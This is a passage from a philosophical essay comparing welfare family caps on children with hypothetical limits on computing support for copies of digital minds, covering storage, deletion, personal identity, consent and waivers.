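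The figure is also a poor measure of what caps did to the poorest families. In 2016, the threshold for deep poverty, half the poverty line, was about $10,000 a year for a family of three. New Jersey's full grant for such a family was about $5,100 a year, so a family with no other income was in deep poverty with or without the cap. Losing $102 a month made that family much poorer but did not raise the deep poverty rate. Any increase in the rate would have had to come mostly from families with earnings or other income.

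The same article said that caps cause lifelong damage to children's learning, again without naming a study. Vivian Thorp, the Californian mother who stole food after the state refused to pay for two of her daughters, told PBS that her children still had physical ailments from poor nutrition. Her account is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but we can't tell from one family how common such damage was.

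Research published in 2022 linked seven restrictive welfare policies to increases in child neglect and foster care placements between 2004 and 2016. NCCP's *A 50-State Comparison of TANF Policy Settings Linked to Child Well-Being* (2026) lists the policies, which do not include family caps but do include drug testing, shorter time limits, and withdrawing a whole family's benefit when a parent breaks the work rules.

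Caps could still contribute to neglect, since they make benefits less generous, and NCCP says that the generosity of benefits also predicts children's well-being. Withdrawing the whole benefit also leaves a child in much the same position as Dajohn, in a household with no cash grant. But the seven policies are not evidence that caps put children into foster care.

### Whether a copy could share or earn

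A copy that shares a budget with its lineage is in a similar position to a child in a family whose support is capped. The original might run more slowly so that the copy could run at normal speed, much as parents skip meals for their children. If the original shared none of its computing, the copy would bear the whole loss.

A lineage could also lose its support the way Dajohn's family did. Suppose an original is entitled to 100 units of computing a month and shares them with four copies that have no entitlement of their own. If the original stops running, the allocation ends and the copies get nothing. A government could prevent this by transferring the entitlement to one of the surviving copies, as California could have transferred Derrick's to Dajohn.

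Unlike a child, a copy may lose nothing under a cap if it quickly finds a job that covers its running costs.

Such jobs might not last. Shulman and Bostrom warn that competition could push wages down to running costs. If it did, wages would match the running costs of the most efficient mind available, and older minds that need more computing for the same work would earn less than they cost to run.

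Suppose the newest type of mind can write a report using £1 of computing, while an older copy needs £1.50. Once competition pushes the price of a report down to £1, the older copy loses 50p on each one. Working longer hours increases its losses, and running at half speed does not help because it halves the copy's output along with its costs.

The owner of the hardware would make more money by deleting the older copy and running a newer mind in its place. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this very common. Many digital minds would then be as mature as adults and able to live for a very long time, but would die soon after their creation unless someone subsidised them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this could give these minds an especially strong claim to support, if dying young is a great loss for a being that could have lived much longer.

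A copy's ability to earn is therefore a weaker reason for a cap than it seems. Being able to earn protects a copy that knows something its competitors do not, such as a particular client's history, and it protects copies more generally if permits keep their numbers low. But a rule that assumed every copy could find work would fail obsolete copies first, and they could do little about it.

### Slowed, stored or deleted

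When money runs short, a child has to live on less, but a copy can also experience less time. Suppose a copy costs £1,000 a year to run at normal speed, and a cap leaves its lineage only £1,000 to spend on it over the next ten years. The lineage's choices are shown here beside the case of a child who spends ten years in a capped family. The example ignores the small cost of storage.

| What happens | Years of life experienced in the decade | Situation after ten years |
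|---|---:|---|
| The copy runs at a tenth of normal speed | 1 | It has been out of step with other people throughout |
| The copy runs normally for a year, then goes into storage | 1 | It can resume, with a gap of nine years |
| The copy runs normally for a year, then the lineage deletes it | 1 | Nothing remains to resume |
| The child grows up with less money | 10 | Childhood is over, or nearly so |

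Slowing a copy means it experiences fewer hours in a year, but it does not make the copy hungry or cold, and each hour can be as pleasant as before. At a tenth of normal speed, an hour-long conversation would seem to last six minutes, with everyone talking ten times too fast. The copy could still exchange letters with friends or work on a problem alone, but it would struggle with any job that involved talking to people.

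A pause stops the copy completely. If it stays loaded on its hardware, it can resume at once, so pausing for an hour while electricity is expensive might bother it no more than a nap. Moving it into storage frees the hardware for someone else. The copy then depends on somebody to keep the file safe, find a machine that can still run it and pay for the electricity.

Storage can even give a copy a longer life. If the price of computing halves while the copy is stored, the same savings will buy twice as much running time when it wakes. A child cannot put off eating until food is cheaper. Children also keep growing up while they are poor, which is why a few years of poverty can affect their schooling and earnings long afterwards. A copy comes out of storage unchanged, although it too may be worse off later if its skills have gone out of date.

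Some ways of saving computing power would do more lasting damage than slowing or storing a copy. An operator could delete some of the copy's memories, or replace the copy with a smaller program that roughly imitated it. The copy would then be less capable, perhaps permanently, which is a closer parallel to childhood malnutrition.

Deletion is usually the greatest loss, though its size depends on what survives elsewhere. If an original makes a copy and deletes it a minute later, the original still has all but the last minute of the copy's memories. If the copy has lived separately for ten years, deletion destroys ten years of memories and ends its friendships. A recent backup would reduce this loss, but only if somebody eventually ran it.

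### Which interests decide the comparison

Whether a copy in storage is worse off than a child in poverty depends partly on whether calendar time or experienced time matters. Shulman and Bostrom think experienced time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life. On this view, a copy may lose very little from nine years in storage if it later lives as long as it would have otherwise. But if its hardware or funding will end on a fixed date, it loses a year of life for each year in storage.

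People also disagree about whether anything can harm a mind that feels nothing. Hunger and worry are bad for a child while they last. A stored copy has no bad experiences, so someone who thinks only felt suffering matters would say that neither storage nor painless deletion harms it. Most people would object to the claim about deletion, because death takes away the good experiences someone would have had, and permanent storage does too.

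A copy may also care about things besides its own experiences, such as finishing a book or seeing a human friend again while the friend is alive. Ten years in storage could frustrate those aims even if the copy later lived for centuries. This objection is weaker if the copy agreed to the storage and knew when it would wake.

Deletion also raises a question about identity. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Deleting the copy after a minute is like losing a minute of memory if it is another instance, but it is a death if the copy is a new person. This doubt does not arise for a third child, who is plainly a different person from the first two.

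On most of these views, a short period in storage with a guaranteed restart is a smaller loss than years of childhood poverty. Permanent storage or deletion is a much larger loss than any that the British and Dutch studies found, unless only felt suffering matters or the copy is another instance of a mind that is still running. A welfare office that stopped paying for a copy could not be sure which view was right, but storage is cheap, so it could keep the file and restart the copy if it later decided it had made a mistake.

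## Can a copy complain of a rule its original accepted?

A copy that cannot get computing may object that it had no part in its own creation. The office that refused to pay could answer that the copy would never have existed without the cap, an argument people sometimes make about children too. It could also point out that the copy, unlike any child, remembers accepting the cap.

### Owing one's existence to a decision

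The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is hard to explain how creating people can wrong them. A couple who wait a few months before conceiving will almost certainly have a different child, because the child will come from a different egg and sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his example of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby and so gives it a bad start in life. Most people think she should have waited, but waiting would not have given this child a better start, since any baby she had in her twenties would have been somebody else. If the child's life is worth living, it is hard to say that her decision made the child worse off.

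This is the non-identity problem, which arises for anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. Some philosophers keep that principle and conclude that the girl did nothing wrong. Others reject it and say she should have had the better-off child, whoever that turned out to be.

A defender of the British limit could similarly argue that a third child born in 2022 has no complaint, because it would never have existed if its parents had waited until they could afford another baby. That may be a good defence of the parents, but it does not help the government, because the child has already been born when the government decides whether to pay. The child will exist whether or not the government pays £293 that month, and it will be better off with the money. A hospital could not justify refusing to treat a premature baby by saying that the baby would not exist if its parents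 had waited.

The problem does weaken complaints about the original legislation. If Parliament had rejected the limit in 2016, many couples would have conceived at different times and had different children. A child born in 2022 therefore cannot easily claim that the 2016 Act made its whole life worse. It can still complain that the government has refused to support it since birth.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) take a similar view of artificial minds in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that the fact that we created an AI would not appreciably reduce our duties to it, and would probably add duties like those of a parent to a child. Taxpayers who had no part in creating a copy may not have these additional duties, which belong to its creators, but they cannot use the copy's origin as a reason to ignore its needs.

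For copies, the non-identity problem may not excuse the creator. An original could wait a year until it has more money and then start the same saved file, and that copy would have the same memories and character as one started today. If the two would be the same individual, a copy started today can complain that its creator started it too early. Someone who thinks each run of a program creates a new individual would disagree.

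### If the alternative to a cap is a ban

A defender can tie the copy's existence more closely to the cap. In a hypothetical case, a parliament would ban copying if copies could claim public support, so it allows copying only on condition that they never can. An original then makes a copy, which finds a little work and has a slow, precarious life that is still worth living. The copy would not exist without the cap, so the defender says it has no reason to wish parliament had chosen differently.

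The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a much worse bargain with the same structure. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. Without the contract, they would have had a different child or none. The slave's life is hard but worth living, and the child might even have agreed to the terms if it could have been asked beforehand. Kavka still thought the couple's conduct was outrageous, partly because they had used their control over the child's existence to impose unfair terms on it.

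*Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) develops this objection. People can exploit someone who gains from the deal, as when a rescuer demands $10,000 to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but the price is unfair because people expect such help for free.

The defender may ask how creating someone on bad terms can be worse than not creating them at all. Rendall reports Parfit's answer in the case of the slave child, which is that the couple were free to remain childless, but if they had a child, they ought to have had a free one. Similarly, a man may refuse to make a great sacrifice to save a stranger's arms, but if he makes it, he should not save only one arm when he could just as easily save both. A parliament might likewise be entitled to ban copying without being entitled to allow it on any terms it likes.

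The comparison is weaker if support is expensive, because saving the second arm requires no extra sacrifice. Rendall gives the example of a poor couple who can meet a child's basic needs but will need her to work from age fourteen to help support the family. He thinks they do nothing wrong by having her. If they spent her wages on luxuries, they would be exploiting her. A government that taxed copies while they worked and refused to help them when they lost their jobs would be more like the couple who spent her wages on luxuries.

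A government with no money to spare has a better excuse, but Rendall's account would still restrict copying. He puts basic needs before fair shares. Society should first keep the proportion of wretched lives as low as possible, then raise existing people to a decent standard of living before adding new ones. He leaves open whether society may add people whose lives would be worth living but could never reach that standard. If society may not add such people, a parliament that cannot support more copies should not allow them.

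The defender also assumes that the copy benefited from the cap by coming into existence. The philosopher David Heyd denies that we can compare how well off someone is with how well off they would have been if they had never existed. If he is right, existence was not a benefit to the copy. A ban would not deprive the copy of anything either, since there would be no copy. It would disadvantage the originals that wanted copies and anyone who hoped to profit from the copies' work.

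Parliament could also require a creation bond instead of a ban, or support existing copies and forbid new ones. The defender may reply that no parliament would allow copying if it expected to break its condition later. That is a reason for parliaments to keep their promises. But a promise between parliament and the original does not normally bind anyone else, so the defender needs to show that the copy was a party to it.

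### One mind continuing as two

A copy may remember reading the rule, thinking it over and accepting it. Whether it made that decision depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this question literally one of life and death, because the answer determines what a person can survive.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) begins with the common belief that any future person must be either us or someone else. His best-known challenge to this belief is fission, in which one person continues as two. In the imagined case, surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the patient's character and seem to remember the patient's life.

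The two survivors cannot both be the patient, because they are separate people who could live in different countries. It would be arbitrary to say that only one of them is the patient, but it is also odd to say that the patient has died. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say the patient had survived, and it is hard to see why the success of the other would mean that the patient had died. Parfit concluded that psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, is what matters in survival, rather than strict identity. The patient has this connection with both survivors.

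On this view, an original about to copy itself is as closely connected to the copy as to the mind that will remain on its old machine. Bostrom and Shulman take a compatible position, that moving a mind from one computer to another can give it what it wants from survival and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. If the hardware makes no difference, the copy inherits the original's decision to accept the cap.

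But if the copy is close enough to the original to be bound by its earlier choices, it should also share the original's entitlement. Suppose the original keeps its 100 units of computing a month and the copy gets nothing. An official cannot fairly tell the copy that it accepted the cap and then refuse it access to the account because the account belongs to someone else.

On a rival view, the copy is a new person. If a person is a particular continuing body or machine, the original carries on where it was and the copy's life begins when it first runs. The copy seems to remember pressing the button, but the original pressed it. Copying fits this view better than Parfit's surgery does, because the original's machine keeps running, whereas both halves of the patient's brain leave the old body. If the copy is a new person, the innocence argument would protect it as fully as it protects a child.

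Responsibility may not depend on identity, though. John Locke held that people are accountable only for the actions of a self to which their present consciousness extends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. A copy that remembers the decision seems to meet this condition, whatever hardware it runs on. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker consider strict identity irrelevant to moral responsibility, but disagrees with them. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, a copy could be a new person and still be responsible for the original's choice.

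Memory cannot be enough by itself, because an unrelated mind given a memory of accepting the cap would not have accepted it. An exact copy has a stronger connection to the decision because it also has the character and reasons that produced it.

Bostrom and Shulman also tentatively suggest that related copies share some rights and responsibilities. A copy could then be responsible for a decision it neither made nor remembers, as a business partner can owe debts that another partner ran up. But the suggestion covers rights as well, so it would be selective to hold every copy responsible for the original's decision while leaving the original in sole control of the account.

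### When somebody designs the consent

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may fail to protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. A company could engineer a mind to agree to whatever the company wanted. It could also find one unusually compliant mind and let it copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A survey might find that nearly all those workers had accepted the cap, because employers did not want minds that refused.

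In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales discusses the servile Delta caste in the novel *Brave New World*. Their keepers show Delta babies flowers and then give them electric shocks, so that they grow up hating nature and don't waste time on it. Bales argues that moulding people into servants seems to impair their autonomy, and he raises the same concern about shaping the desires of AI systems.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a programmer may have no neutral default. Human parents can leave a child's genes alone, but anyone who builds a machine intelligence has to choose its goals or how to train it. This is a good reason not to object to every designed preference, but it does little to justify designing a mind to refuse help it needs, particularly if the refusal saves the designer money.

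Approval after the fact is weak evidence for the same reason. Bostrom and Shulman want AIs to be likely to approve of having been created, but they also say people should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve.

One proposed safeguard, which humans could not use, is to let earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. If an official suspected that an employer had altered a worker before the worker signed away its support, the official could restart a version saved before the alteration and ask whether it would have signed. That version would also need support, at least while it considered the question.

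### Five copies and who answers for them

The table shows who would be responsible for an unsupported copy if it continues the original, if it is a new person, or if its lineage is collectively responsible.

| Case | The copy continues the original | The copy is a new person | The lineage is collectively responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original copies itself, knowing the rule | The original and the copy | The original | The whole lineage |
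| A company copies a worker | The company; the worker and copy too if the worker freely agreed | The company; the worker too if it freely agreed | The company; the lineage too if the worker freely agreed |
| A thief copies a mind | The thief | The thief | The thief |
| A copy makes further copies | That copy and the copies it made | That copy | Everyone, perhaps including the first original |
| A copy has lived apart for twenty years | The original and the copy, both less than at first | The original | The lineage, if it still makes sense to treat it as one group |

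The case for holding a copy to its original's decision is strongest when the original knew the rule, but it can fail if the original saved itself before learning of it. Suppose an original saves itself at noon, reads about the cap at one o'clock and starts the saved file at two. The copy has no memory of the cap or of accepting it. A government that wanted to rely on the copy's consent would have to require originals to decide before saving themselves.

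The original's expectations also matter. If it was sure it would keep the account, it was agreeing that somebody else would go without money, whereas if it expected to continue as both minds, it was accepting a loss for itself. The copy remembers which the original expected, and an original that thought only about keeping its own money hardly agreed to live without any.

A worker may agree to be copied by its employer only because it will lose its job otherwise. The copy will remember that pressure as well as agreeing. Bostrom and Shulman say nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent for work without that consent. The employer can easily ask the copy again once it is running, but the answer will mean little if refusing leads to deletion. Even if the worker agreed freely, the company started the copy for profit and ought to pay for the copy's support before the worker does.

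**A stolen mind.** If someone steals a mind and copies it, the thief is responsible on every view. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy involving digital minds can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The copy might remember using a weak password, but that was not a decision to have a copy. Britain's exception for non-consensual conception rested on a similar judgment about the mother. The copy's claim is even stronger, because it is both a duplicate of the thief's victim and a newcomer with nowhere to live.

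An original, A, might make a copy, B, which later makes its own copy, C. C would remember both decisions to copy, but A would remember only its own, because B made C after separating from A. If responsibility follows memory and character, C may inherit responsibility for B's choice, but A does not. A lineage share would still reduce A's support. To justify this, a government would have to rely on collective responsibility or argue that A knew B would probably want copies too.

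According to a summary of Parfit's essay, he treats psychological connection as a matter of degree and holds that past commitments bind less as it weakens. A copy that has spent twenty years raising a family may have little in common with the mind that accepted the cap. The original has also changed over those twenty years, so if the agreement no longer binds the copy, the original cannot rely on it to keep the whole account.

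Someone who thinks the copy is a new person would say it was never bound, so the twenty years make no difference. This view is simpler to apply than one that requires measuring how much two minds still have in common. But it gives the copy a full claim on its first day, when it still agrees with the original about almost everything, perhaps including the cap.

### Can anyone give up support for a future self?

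Suppose the copy does continue the original, and the original understood the rule and accepted it freely. The copy has still run out of computing power. Human adults can damage their own futures by spending their savings or refusing medical treatment, so a government might think it should respect the original's choice too.

Parfit raised the possibility that people created in bad conditions implicitly waive their rights if they are glad to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to heart surgery on an unconscious patient. Cutting open someone's chest would ordinarily violate their rights, but we assume that a patient who urgently needs the surgery would agree to it. David Velleman replies that a child who is glad to be born has not waived its birthright. The surgical comparison is especially weak when applied to a copy asking for computing, because the patient needs the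 operation to live, but the copy does not need the government to refuse it support.

An explicit waiver is harder to dismiss, but waivers can harm people who would rather not sign them. Rendall adapts an example from Arthur Kuflik in which 1,000 people want ten flats. If tenants can waive their right to a habitable home, landlords will choose those who waive it. Each successful tenant may be glad of the chance to sign, but tenants as a group get worse flats. Governments often make such rights impossible to waive, even though this can exclude people who would have accepted less. Rendall notes that a minimum wage may exclude less capable workers in this way.

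Originals competing for copying permits would be in the same position as the tenants. If a government gave preference to those that waived support, a cautious original would have to sign a waiver or go without a copy. Soon every new copy might be subject to one, and the guarantee would apply only to minds that already existed. A rule against waivers would prevent this, but some originals that sincerely wanted to take the risk would lose the chance.

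Parfit's view adds a reason to distrust long-lasting waivers. If a much later self is in some ways like another person, the earlier self has less authority to give up what the later one needs. A waiver for the next hour is much easier to defend, because the copy will still have nearly the same plans and wishes. A government could let an original agree that its copy will run more slowly during a short project, then require the copy to decide for itself whether to continue. It could also let minds waive generous support but not the minimum they need to keep running.

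### Dividing the account before the split

An original that expects to continue as either branch may have a selfish reason to share with its copy. What follows is a constructed argument, which nobody should attribute to Parfit or to Bostrom and Shulman. It has four premises:

1. Before copying, the original should expect an equal chance of finding itself as either branch.
2. It should care equally about what happens to each branch.
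3. Extra computing helps a branch that has little more than it helps a branch that has plenty.
4. The two branches will have the same needs and prospects.

If all four are true, the original should divide its computing equally. Suppose it has 100 units a month and gives *x* to one branch, leaving 100 − *x* for the other. If *u* is how much good a given amount of computing does, the original's expected benefit is:

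½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(100 − *x*)

When each additional unit does less good than the last, this is highest at *x* = 50. The table uses the square root of the computing as an example of diminishing returns and compares it with a case where every unit does equal good.

| Division between the branches | Expected benefit with diminishing returns | Expected benefit if every unit helps equally |
|---|---:|---:|
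| 100 and 0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 80 and 20 | 6.7 | 50 |
| 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 50 |

The main objection to the premise about equal chances is that the original may have no chance of becoming the copy. If the copy is a new person, the original will certainly remain the original, and a selfish original should keep everything. Parfit's view creates a different difficulty, because the original continues as both branches and there is no hidden fact about which one it will be. But the argument can work without chances if the original cares equally about both futures. It can then add up the benefits to both instead of averaging them, and the best division is still 50 and 50.

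Equal concern is also open to question. An original that cares mainly about finishing a book might prefer to give all 100 units to one branch, without minding which, so that at least one can work at full speed. Prudence does not clearly require it to put comfort in both lives ahead of the book.

The premise about diminishing returns may fail for computing. Shulman and Bostrom expect the benefit of running faster to be close to proportional at low speeds, so twice the computing would give about twice as much experienced life. In that case every division has the same expected benefit, as the last column shows. An original that disliked risk would still choose equal shares, but one that liked risk might not.

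The branches may also differ in what they need. The original might have a human child to support, while the copy has a well-paid job waiting. Equal shares would then leave the original worse off, so before the copying, an original that might become either branch should give more to the one with the child.

A change in procedure could make the uncertainty real even if the copy is a new person. Technicians could pause the original, make the copy and wake both minds in identical virtual rooms. Each would remember being the original, and neither would know which was the copy. They could then choose how to divide the account before learning which they were. Both would have reason to protect themselves against being the one without it. An original that was certain it would keep the account might refuse beforehand, so a government would probably have to require the procedure.

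Even then, the two minds could divide only the computing the original already had. If the original had 100 units and each mind needed 60 to keep running, an equal split would leave each 10 units short, no matter how willingly they had agreed to it.
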